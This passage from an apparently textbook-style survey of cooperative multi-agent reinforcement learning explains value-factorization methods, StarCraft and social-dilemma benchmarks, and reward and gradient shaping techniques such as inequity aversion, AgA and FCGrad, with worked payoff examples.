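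Rashid and colleagues' own method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a small neural network that mixes the agents' values. The network can combine them in complicated ways and take the full state into account, but raising one agent's value must never lower Q_tot. QMIX enforces this by keeping the mixing weights non-negative. Each agent's own best action is therefore part of the team's best joint action, so the designer can discard the mixing network after training. In the two-step game, QMIX learned the payoffs correctly and received a payoff of 8.

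QMIX still can't represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at that same moment, as in the climbing game, where A's best reply to left is top, to centre is middle and to right is bottom. This limit doesn't always lead to a bad policy. If the 0 in the last table were a 2, QMIX couldn't represent the game, but Rashid and colleagues found that it would still choose the actions with a reward of 8.

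In other games it goes badly wrong. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives an example in which QMIX values the best joint action at −12 when it is worth 8, and picks a different one. This happens even with unlimited computing power and every action tried, so longer training won't fix it. *MAVEN* (2019) proves that, in a certain family of games with a fixed training budget, QMIX becomes less likely to learn the best action as it explores more. That fits the climbing game, where top looks bad because the partner acts randomly.

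Later tests showed the same weakness. In *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), two agents receive 12 if both choose their first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX and a later method, QPLEX, failed to learn these payoffs, while two methods without the restriction recovered them. One of those, QTRAN, did poorly when Rashid and colleagues tried it on harder tasks, so a method that can represent a game will not necessarily learn it.

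VDN and QMIX produce a value for each agent as a by-product of fitting the team's return. These values are easy to mistake for individual rewards, but all the agents share one reward, even when a paper plots a separate value for each. Rashid and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, an agent's Qᵢ doesn't estimate any expected return.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues took another route to credit assignment in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017). Their method, COMA, trains a critic, a network that estimates the team's return Q for any joint action. For each agent, it then compares the joint action that the team took with what would have happened, on average, if that agent had acted differently and all the others had done the same:

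Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(a′) · Q(s, (a′, u₋ᵢ)).

Here u is the joint action and u₋ᵢ is the other agents' part of it. The sum runs over all the actions a′ that agent i might have taken, each weighted by its probability under the agent's policy πᵢ. The term after the minus sign is the counterfactual baseline.

Suppose both agents in the climbing game still act at random and have just played bottom and centre, for a reward of 6. Against centre, A's three actions average −5.67, so A's advantage is 11.67. Against bottom, B's three actions average 3.67, so B's advantage is 2.33. The same reward is a strong signal for A, whose choice avoided a −30, and a weak one for B. If A had played top against centre, its advantage would have been −24.33. A therefore learns to avoid top, the action needed to reach the reward of 11, even though COMA assigns credit correctly.

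### The StarCraft benchmarks and their limits

Researchers now use VDN, QMIX and COMA mostly as baselines. They have usually compared them on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues describe in the same paper as QMIX. SMAC is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II, such as five marines against six. Each unit on one side is controlled by a separate agent that sees only what is near that unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The agents share a reward for damage, kills and victory, and results are reported as the percentage of battles won. QMIX had the highest overall win rate across 14 scenarios with up to 27 agents. COMA did clearly worse than VDN, QMIX and even independent Q-learning.

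SMAC's learning agents fight a scripted enemy, so researchers disagree about whether it counts as fully cooperative. It does if the term refers to the learning agents' rewards, but *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reserves the term for tasks without any opponents, even scripted ones.

Newer methods achieve near-optimal scores on the original SMAC battles. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) takes these scores as a sign that SMAC has little randomness and little hidden information. Since the battles hardly vary, a team can win some of them with a memorized sequence of moves. This weakness led to a successor, SMACv2, which randomizes unit types and starting positions so that agents meet situations they haven't trained on.

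The successor is much harder. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports that QMIX won 26% of five-against-five battles after 2.9 million training steps, and 5% of battles with ten units against eleven after about 1.6 million. These runs were short, so the figures are weak evidence of the best QMIX could do.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily test every difficulty, though. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method meant to overcome QMIX's restriction, but the method barely beats QMIX on SMACv2. The paper's explanation is that SMACv2 kept SMAC's reward design, whose payoffs are nearly monotonic, so the restriction does little harm there. Even the top-scoring method on SMACv2 could therefore fail at the climbing game.

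*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger improvement. Its method, which keeps track of good alternatives to the current best action, beat the baselines in every SMACv2 scenario tried. Both papers tested their own methods, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than either.

Doubts extend beyond StarCraft to MABrax, where several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot. According to *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), agents completely unaware of the others still do reasonably well in some of these tasks. A good score there may therefore involve very little coordination. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues developed diagnostic tests to check whether agents have to infer hidden facts from their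 history and coordinate using local information, or whether something simpler is enough. They applied the tests to 37 scenarios from five popular benchmarks.

A reader can check a result by looking for a deliberately handicapped baseline, such as agents without memory or agents that can't see their teammates. If these agents score about as well as the proposed method, the task didn't need the coordination that the paper claims. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also advises reporting more than the team's return.

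### Partners from another training run

In most of these experiments, researchers test agents with the partners they trained with and call the result the self-play score. To get a cross-play score, they train several teams separately and then pair agents from different teams, who have had no chance to learn about each other. Doing well in these pairings is called zero-shot coordination. The agents still share a reward, so this problem differs from meeting partners with conflicting interests.

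Self-play and cross-play scores can differ widely. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, each of two agents has two actions, and both get 10 if they choose the same one and 0 if they don't. Pairs of independent learners quickly learned to match, so their self-play score is 10. They settled on each action in about half of the runs, so an agent paired with a partner from another run would match it about half the time, for a cross-play score of about 5.

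The gap is much wider in their penalty game, here with a penalty of −100.

| | B: left | B: centre | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: top** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **A: middle** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A: bottom** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

Matignon and colleagues found that plain Q-learning reached one of the two 10s in 97% of trials. The game is symmetric, so about half of those pairs should end up in each corner. If so, agents from successful runs would average −45 in cross-play, halfway between 10 and −100, despite the algorithm's nearly perfect results in self-play. Two strangers would do better to play middle and centre, which earns them only 2 but is the only equilibrium that doesn't require them to have settled on a corner beforehand.

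Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, has become a standard test because it is full of such conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own, have to play cards in the right order, and share a single score. They can tell teammates about their cards only by giving a limited number of hints, so a good player considers why a teammate gave a particular hint. One pair might learn that "this card is red" means "play it now", while another learns that it means "keep it for later". Each convention works well as long as both players use it, but if a player from the first pair plays with one from the second, the hint can lead to a ruinous move even though both are doing their best for the team.

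The problem is more physical in Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for the dishes they serve. Two cooks who meet in a narrow passage must coordinate on who steps aside. Cooks that trained together may have learned a convention that leaves the passage blocked when one of them works with a newcomer.

Cross-play between copies of one algorithm is also a fairly easy test, because the agents share a training method. People and agents built by other groups may have habits that no copy would develop. Self-play results alone, in Hanabi, Overcooked or any other environment, don't show that agents can work with anyone except their training partners.

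### What a high team score is evidence of

A high score on a demanding version of these tasks is evidence that the agents can act sensibly on incomplete information and fit their actions to one another's. If their cross-play scores are also high, they can do so without private conventions. Self-interested agents need these skills too, because an agent that can't coordinate may fail to reach a good outcome even when reaching it is in its interest.

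The team's score can't show whether an agent would give up some of its own reward to help the others, because agents with a shared reward never face that choice. In a StarCraft battle, one unit may draw the enemy's fire and die so that the others can win, but it gives up no reward by doing so, since its reward rises by exactly as much as theirs. The same is true of a team of language models trained on one reward.

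Success at these problems also doesn't predict success at social dilemmas. If both players of the donation game learn from the sum of their payoffs, each gift adds 2 to that sum whatever the other player does, so VDN can represent the game perfectly, and even agents that ignore each other should learn to give. If each player learns from its own payoff instead, keeping is again better by 5, however well the agents can coordinate. The climbing game has no conflict of interest, but VDN's sum of per-agent values fails on it, as do most runs of independent Q-learning.

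## How to establish that a game contains a social dilemma

Agents can have different reward functions without being in conflict. Suppose two delivery robots each earn a reward for their own parcels but work in separate buildings. Neither can affect the other's reward, so each does what is best for the pair by maximizing its own. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) notes that the rewards of self-interested agents could conflict but don't have to, since the agents may find policies that benefit all of them. A paper that reports cooperation between agents with separate rewards therefore also has to show that the game gave them a reason not to cooperate.

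### Four payoffs

For two players with two actions each, four payoffs settle the question. R is the reward each player gets if both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

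1. R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S: always cooperating is better than taking turns to exploit each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The donation game meets all four. The table compares it with two other classic games, using Leibo and colleagues' payoffs for those two.

| Game | R | T | P | S | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
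|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 2 | 7 | 0 | −5 | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |

The third condition is the least obvious. If T in the donation game were 10 instead of 7, two players who took turns giving would each average 2.5 a round, more than the 2 they each get when both give every round. It would then be wrong to label giving in every round "cooperate".

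A reader should also check which half of the fourth condition holds. In Stag Hunt, a player who expects its partner to cooperate gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it has no incentive to defect. Agents that cooperate there have solved a problem of trust, whereas agents that cooperate in the donation game each pass up a gain of 5 from defecting.

Fear can arise even between agents that share a reward. If the climbing game is reduced to top and middle for agent A, and left and centre for agent B, both agents get 11 for top and left, 7 for middle and centre, and −30 for the other two combinations. If top and left count as cooperating, then R = 11, P = 7 and T = S = −30, which meets all four conditions although neither agent can gain at the other's expense. Greed can't arise this way, because a shared reward makes T equal to S, and S has to be less than R, so T can't be greater than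 R. Checking the inequalities is therefore not enough, and it is also necessary to find out what each agent is rewarded for.

### From single actions to whole policies

In games that last many steps, the labels "cooperate" and "defect" apply to whole policies. Leibo and colleagues formally define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two sets of policies, one called cooperative and one called defecting, that have no policy in common. Choose a policy πC from the first set and πD from the second, and let the players start from state s. The four payoffs are now expected long-run returns:

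- R(s) is what each player gets if both follow πC.
- P(s) is what each gets if both follow πD.
- S(s) is what a player following πC gets against πD.
- T(s) is what a player following πD gets against πC.

The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which these returns satisfy the inequalities.

The sets of cooperative and defecting policies needn't cover every possible policy. Cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so researchers choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the higher one as defecting, and those in between as neither.

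Nobody can calculate the four returns by hand for a game of this size, so Leibo and colleagues estimate them:

1. Train some agents in conditions that lead to cooperative behaviour, and others in conditions that lead to defection.
2. Draw policies from the two sets and have them play an episode of the game in question against each other.
3. Record each player's return in the matching cell of a two-by-two table.
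4. Repeat until the averages settle, then check the inequalities.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix, which models each player's choice of a whole policy as one decision made at the start.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tried this on two games, in which each agent learned independently from its own reward. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each player can also fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while after two hits. Hitting the other player earns nothing directly, but removing them gives the attacker time alone with the apples.

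The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player hit by the beam stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting. Agents used the beam more when apples were scarce or absences were long. The researchers took cooperative policies from the settings with little beam use and defecting policies from those with heavy use, then played them against each other. Most of the settings that satisfied the inequalities were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because two aggressive players tend to remove each other in turn, so each gets some time alone, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does.

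In Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius is rewarded, and the reward is larger if both are there. Unlike the hunters in Tan's last experiments, a wolf can make the catch alone. This time the researchers varied the radius and the bonus for a joint capture, and measured cooperation as the average number of wolves present at a capture. A larger radius or bonus led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and hunting together, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other. Depending on the settings, the empirical matrix was a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

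"Cooperative" describes nearly opposite behaviour in Gathering and Wolfpack. A cooperative player in Gathering leaves its rival alone and can largely ignore it, while a cooperative wolf has to track its partner and time its movements to match. Larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, made agents defect more in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming at a moving rival, and less in Wolfpack, where the hard skill is hunting together. An agent in Gathering may therefore count as cooperative only because it never learned to aim. The payoff matrix can't show this because it contains only the returns of finished policies, not how hard they were to learn.

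### More than two players

A full payoff table for five players would need five dimensions. But if the players are interchangeable, a player's return depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others cooperate. A Schelling diagram plots the return from cooperating and the return from defecting as two curves against the number of other players who cooperate.

In a public goods game, for example, four players have 10 units each and decide whether to put them into a pot. The organizer multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including those who put nothing in. Each contribution of 10 becomes 16 and returns 4 to every player, so contributing leaves the contributor 6 units worse off.

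| Other players who contribute | Return from contributing | Return from keeping | Gain from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 | 6 |

In every row, a player gets 6 more by keeping than by contributing, so the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes. Everyone then gets 10, whereas everyone would get 16 if all contributed.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses these curves to extend the definition to any number of players. Everyone cooperating must be better than everyone defecting (here 16 against 10) and better than cooperating alone (16 against 4). There must also be fear, greed or both. Fear means that defecting yields more reward when few others cooperate, as in the first row, and greed means that it yields more when many do, as in the last.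 This definition leaves out the condition about taking turns.

A free rider's higher score within a group isn't evidence of a social dilemma. The right comparison is between a player's payoffs from contributing and from free-riding while the others' choices stay the same. Suppose the organizer multiplies the pot by 5 and two of the four players contribute. The contributors get 25 each and the free riders get 35 each, but either free rider would get more, 37.5, if it also contributed.

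The game is a dilemma only if the multiplier is greater than 1 and less than the number of players, which is 4 in this example, as *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) explains. If the multiplier is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total payoff, so contributing nothing is best for the group as well as for each player. If it is above 4, players get back more than they contribute, so even selfish players contribute.

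### Cleanup and Harvest

Two grid-world games have become standard examples of dilemmas with many players. In Hughes and colleagues' versions, five agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they eat, and any agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another's by 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but only if a separate body of water is clean enough. As waste builds up in the water, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow, so some agent has to leave the field and clean the water. Everyone can then eat the apples, including agents that never cleaned. This is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals make a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares.

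Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which individuals are tempted to use up something that all share. An apple is more likely to grow back when more apples are within two squares of it. The chance per step is 5% with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1, but no more apples grow there for the rest of the episode.

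The game comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), where agents temporarily removed each other instead of imposing fines. Agents could be stripping the apple patches simply because they had learned poorly, so the researchers first trained one agent alone on a small map. It learned to harvest sustainably. In a group, agents moved at random at the start of training and left plenty of apples. After about 900 episodes they harvested so well that they exhausted the supply, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. An agent alone gains by leaving an apple, but in a group the others may eat it. Comparing the two cases helps to separate a conflict of interest from a lack of skill.

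To draw the Schelling diagrams, Hughes and colleagues needed cooperators and defectors, which they produced by changing the environment. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from taking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. Both diagrams satisfied the definition of a social dilemma.

### How much depends on the chosen policies

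Hughes and colleagues write that the diagrams prove their environments are social dilemmas. Strictly, the diagrams show that the chosen policies relate to each other as the definition requires. The definition always refers to two sets of policies, and choosing different sets can change whether an environment counts as a social dilemma.

In a ten-round donation game, the dilemma we find depends on which policies we compare. If the two policies are "always give" and "always keep", then R = 20, T = 70, P = 0 and S = −50, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat gives in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. If it replaces "always give", two tit-for-tat players still get 20 each, but "always keep" gets only 7 against tit-for-tat, which loses 5. Greed is gone from the payoffs, and the game looks like a Stag Hunt. But a third policy, which plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds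 and keeps in the last, gets 25 against tit-for-tat, so the game still has an incentive to exploit a cooperator that the comparison of the other two policies missed.

Published diagrams for versions of Harvest differ in a similar way. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine fast-running environments, took its cooperators from agents trained on a common reward and its defectors from agents trained on individual rewards. Its three versions of Harvest showed fear but not greed, because an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used one language model, GPT-6-Luna, for both roles. It prompted some agents to care about the whole group and others only about their own score, while the game rewarded every agent individually. In its version of Harvest, an agent did better by defecting however many others cooperated,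 so there was both fear and greed. The versions also have different rules, so the choice of policies may not fully explain the difference. But a reader who knows only that a paper used "Harvest" can't tell whether its agents had a reason to defect even when all the others cooperated, or only when they feared others would defect.

Each way of producing cooperators and defectors has a weakness. Blocking over-harvesting guarantees that an agent won't do it, but the agent hasn't chosen restraint. Agents trained on different rewards may differ in skill as well as in how cooperative they are. Giving agents different prompts keeps their abilities and options the same, but "cooperation" then means whatever the model does when told to care about the group.

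Both suites' versions of Cleanup showed greed. Guo, Shi and colleagues report that apples needed at least three cleaners. In the OpenSocialJax version, a single cleaner among defectors earned more than it would have if nobody had cleaned, so there was no fear. Greed without fear is the pattern of Chicken, in which it is an equilibrium for one player to cooperate while the other defects. We should therefore expect some cleaning from purely selfish agents in that version, and cleaning alone doesn't show that they have overcome the dilemma.

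Perolat and colleagues divided agents by whether they used the removal beam. Late in training, an agent got a higher return by using it whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But the group's average return was highest when seven players didn't use it and the rest did. Removing a player leaves fewer agents harvesting the apples, and when the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. In Gathering, frequent use of a very similar beam counts as defection. The payoffs also changed during training. After 500 episodes, each player who gave up the beam lowered everyone else's return. After 3,000, once more than five players had given it up, each additional player who did so raised the returns of those who still used it and lowered the returns of those who didn't.

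When agents are unequal, an average can hide a group that has nothing to gain by defecting. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore draws separate curves for each type of agent in altered versions of Harvest and of Coins, a game in which taking a coin of the partner's colour reduces the partner's reward. In one version of Harvest, some agents received more reward per apple than others, and both types earned a higher reward by defecting than by cooperating.

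Another approach is to ask where self-interested agents end up instead of choosing policies in advance. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) counts a game as a social dilemma if such agents reach an outcome with a lower total payoff than the best available. It distinguishes three increasingly strict kinds. A game qualifies as the second kind if a poor outcome is locally stable, as every Nash equilibrium is. The difference between local stability and Nash equilibrium matters for learning agents because they usually change their policies a little at a time and can get stuck at an outcome that a larger change would improve.

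### Dilemmas that disappear

Even a well-chosen pair of policies tests only one version of a game. Gathering, for example, failed the inequalities under some settings. When apples grew back so fast that one player couldn't collect them all, a player gained nothing by removing the other, and even the agents that gave most weight to future rewards didn't learn to attack. A paper could report perfectly peaceful agents in that setting, under the name of a well-known dilemma, even though the agents had no incentive to attack. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior* sets a good example by checking both versions of its game, since its human participants and simulated agents played with different settings.

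A benchmark meant for studying a social dilemma may not contain one under its default settings. InvestESG, which simulates companies and investors over a century of climate change, was introduced as a benchmark for studying climate investment as a social dilemma. Companies can spend part of their capital on mitigation, which makes damaging heat, rain and drought less likely for everyone. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) tested whether this creates a conflict between individual and collective interests. They used the price of anarchy, which is the highest total return that any joint policy can achieve divided by the total return in the worst equilibrium. With the default settings and random climate events, they estimated it to be close to 1, so the agents lost almost nothing by being selfish. They then gave investors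 such a strong incentive to favour green companies that the investors effectively ignored their own profits, but final mitigation and total wealth hardly changed.

The explanation is the same as for the multiplier in the public goods game. Duque and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which investors never move their money, and found three ranges for the effectiveness of mitigation:

- If it is very low, mitigation costs more than it saves, even for all the companies together, so selfish companies are right not to pay for it.
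- If it is high, a company gains by mitigating for its own sake.
- In between, mitigation pays for the group but not for the company that buys it, and only there do the companies face a dilemma.

In the full simulation, the researchers found a dilemma when they made mitigation 70 times as effective as in the default version. Green incentives then increased total wealth, and the price of anarchy rose.

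The evidence for the full simulation is weaker than the proof for the simplified one because it depends on which policies the trained agents found. If they miss the best joint policy, the estimated price of anarchy will be too low. In the version with the dilemma, agents trained on the sum of all rewards failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. A high price of anarchy doesn't establish a conflict of interest either. In the climbing game it is above 1 because agents with a shared reward can settle for a reward of 7 when 11 is available.

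Social dilemmas can vary in strength. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures this by letting agents exchange rewards and finding the largest share of its own reward that each can keep while still removing the dilemma. In the donation game that share is 7/12, or about 58%, which is equivalent to the threshold of t = 5/6 for mixing an agent's own payoff with the average. The dilemma is harder to remove in the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, where each player can keep at most 40% and has to divide the rest among the other three. For games too complex to calculate, the paper estimates the share by training agents, as it does for three environments from Melting Pot, a widely used collection of multi-agent games.

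## When training changes the agents' interests

A researcher who wants agents to cooperate in a real dilemma can change what the agents learn to maximize. According to Ivanov and colleagues, most work on mixed-motive games treats cooperation as maximizing social welfare, and so lets agents share rewards and private information freely. These methods often raise the total payoff a great deal, but with some of them the agents no longer face the original dilemma.

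### Rewards that count other agents

The most direct method is to train every agent on the common reward, which makes giving dominant in the donation game. Reward exchange, the basis of the self-interest measure described earlier, is a milder version, which Guo and colleagues include in SocialJax. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

Uᵢ = s · rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i.

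An agent's incentive depends on ρ, the weight on another agent's reward divided by the weight on its own. ρ ranges from 0 for individual rewards to 1 for a common reward. In the donation game, the threshold is ρ = 5/7, or about 0.71, for a group of any size, so ρ is easier to compare across papers than the weight on the average reward.

Hughes and colleagues proposed inequity aversion in the 2018 paper that extended social dilemmas to any number of players. Their agents lose reward when payoffs are unequal:

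rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α term works like envy of agents that earn more, and the β term like guilt towards agents that earn less. In the donation game the two payoffs differ by 12 when only one player gives, so an agent's reward becomes:

| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives** | 2 | −5 − 12α |
| **Agent keeps** | 7 − 12β | 0 |

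Guilt removes the temptation to exploit a giving partner once β is above 5/12. Giving when the partner keeps is still worse than keeping, and envy widens the gap. The game is then a Stag Hunt, where both giving and both keeping are equilibria, and no values of α and β make giving dominant.

In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) found that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in a modified version of Cleanup, as did agents trained on their own rewards. Inequity aversion may not have helped because when nobody cleans, nobody eats, so all the agents earn the same and there is no inequity to penalize.

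Social value orientation, which Kevin McKee and colleagues turned into a reward term in 2020, gives each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. In Guo and colleagues' version, the division is an angle, θ(R) = arctan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ), where r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other agents. The agent maximizes

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ_target − θ(R)|,

where w sets how much a missed target costs. An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° that it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° that it gets nothing while they get something.

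Angles are awkward with negative rewards, so suppose every payoff in the donation game is 5 higher, which changes no incentives. Two givers now get 7 each, two keepers get 5 each, and a lone giver gets 0 while its partner gets 12. Giving lowers an agent's payoff by 5 and raises its angle by 45°, from 0° to 45° if the partner gives and from 45° to 90° if the partner keeps. With a target of 90°, giving is therefore dominant if w is more than 1/9 per degree. Giving can't be dominant with a target of 45°, because an agent that gives alone overshoots the target. As with inequity aversion, a large w can at best produce a Stag Hunt.

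Guo and colleagues' results for Cleanup are consistent with this. The total return rose with the target angle, from close to 0 at 0° to 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. But an angle measures only how rewards are divided, not how large they are. In the open version of Harvest, agents with a 90° target left more apples on the map than agents trained on a common reward (38 against 24) but earned less in total (255 against 420). Guo and colleagues observe that agents may leave so many apples for others that the whole group harvests less.

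The label "individualistic" for the 0° target is misleading if it suggests an agent that cares only about its own reward, since that agent would have w = 0. With a positive w and a target of 0°, an agent loses reward whenever others earn something, so it has a reason to harm them. In the Mushrooms environment, where some mushrooms benefit only the other agents, the total return was 6 with the 0° target and 232 with plain individual rewards. A paper that uses the 0° setting as its selfish baseline may therefore exaggerate how badly selfish agents do.

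### Adjusting the gradient

Researchers can also leave the rewards alone and change how agents learn from them. An agent's policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to those parameters raises the objective fastest. In a dilemma, the gradients of an agent's own return and the group's return point in conflicting directions.

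Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, combine the two in a method called Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, or AgA. They work with losses, the negatives of rewards, and replace the usual gradient with

ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_cᵀ ξ_c).

ξ_c is the gradient of the collective loss, and ξ contains the gradients of the agents' own losses. H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss, which describes how ξ_c changes nearby, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Li and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm picks the right sign for λ, the last term steers learning towards stable resting points of the collective objective and away from unstable ones.

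In the donation game, this is the same as changing the reward. If an agent's policy is just its probability of giving, the total payoff is a linear function of the two probabilities, so H_c is zero. Raising an agent's probability of giving increases the total at a rate of 2 and lowers the agent's own payoff at a rate of 5, so for positive λ the agent learns to give only if λ is less than 0.4. It would learn the same from a reward equal to the total plus λ times its own payoff. This limit on λ is equivalent to the threshold of t = 5/6 for mixing an agent's payoff with the average.

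Li and colleagues tested AgA in a two-player public goods game. Each player contributes up to 1, and the pot is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. The total payoff is 3 if both contribute everything and 2 if neither contributes. Over 50 runs, agents that followed their own gradients averaged 2.32, agents that followed the collective gradient 2.81, and AgA agents 2.90. (Each run lasted at most 100 steps, which is probably why the selfish agents had not fallen all the way to 2.)

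AgA does not remove the incentive to stop contributing, though. When both players contribute everything, each gets 1.5, but a player that stops contributing gets 1.75 and leaves its partner with 0.75. The agents stay near full contribution because their learning rule keeps them there. An agent that followed the gradient of its own reward from that point would contribute less.

In Cleanup with five agents, AgA reached an average total reward of 105 over three runs, about 56% more than the next best method. The collective objective that AgA maximized there also included a term for equality, so the gradient formula may not explain the whole difference.

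Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, adjusts the gradient only when the two objectives conflict. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the agent's own expected return and that of the group's average return.
2. If their inner product is zero or positive, follow a weighted sum of the two.
3. If it is negative, take the gradient of whichever return is currently lower and remove the part that works against the other.

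Suppose an agent has two parameters. Its own return rises fastest in the direction (3, −1), and the group's return rises fastest in the direction (0, 2). The inner product of these directions is negative (−2), so they conflict. If the agent earns less than the average, FCGrad starts from (3, −1), removes the part opposed to (0, 2) and follows (3, 0), which helps the agent without hurting the group. In the donation game, where each agent adjusts only its probability of giving, the two gradients are exactly opposed. Removing the opposed part leaves nothing, so the agents stay where they started.

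Kim and Sycara aimed for fairness as well as a high total reward. In their version of Cleanup, two of the four agents started near the apples and two near the waste. When the agents were trained on the collective return, one monopolized the apples while another mostly cleaned. Agents trained with FCGrad earned a similar average reward, but it was split much more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same, fell from 0.56 to 0.22. Agents trained with AgA struggled to learn in this version, although AgA had performed best in the paper that introduced it. Each team tested its own method in its own variant of Cleanup, so neither ranking is settled.

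Kim and Sycara prove that FCGrad never lowers either return and that the two eventually become equal. The proof treats the returns as functions of one agent's parameters, but in training the other agents' parameters change at the same time. The returns also become equal only if conflicts keep recurring, which they admit may not happen in practice. Even then, equal returns do not guarantee an equilibrium, because an agent earning the average may still be able to earn more by leaving the cleaning to others.

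### One network for every agent

Many experiments use one neural network to control all the agents. This saves computation and can also take the place of an incentive to cooperate. Ivanov and colleagues argue that sharing parameters avoids the conflict of interest by building reciprocity into the agents. If an update teaches one agent to exploit the others, the others learn to do the same, because they all use the same network.

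In the donation game, if both players are copies of one network that gives with probability p, each copy earns −5p + 7p = 2p on average. An algorithm that compares whole networks by the return of their copies will therefore settle on p = 1, even though each copy receives only its own payoff. The dilemma disappears because neither copy can give less often than the other.

Common learning algorithms, however, usually estimate how each agent's own action changed its own reward and treat the other agents as part of the environment. By this estimate, giving lowers each copy's reward by 5, so the updates from both copies push the shared network towards keeping. Exploitation still reduces the exploiter's own reward later, but the algorithm doesn't attribute that loss to the update that caused it.

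The agents in SocialJax's main training curves share one network, but those with individual rewards still behaved selfishly in many environments and often earned less than those with a common reward. So a reader can't assume that sharing parameters causes cooperation, or that it has no effect on the results. Checking for an effect requires comparing shared with separate networks, since agents that cooperated only with copies of themselves may have done so because they were copies.

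### The same game under different rewards

Researchers can measure the effect of changing the reward by keeping a game's rules fixed and varying only what the agents maximize. Guo and colleagues did this in all nine SocialJax environments, using independent PPO, a standard algorithm, and five reward-exchange ratios. The table gives the mean total return in five of the environments.

| Environment | Individual (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | Common (ρ = 1) |
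|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

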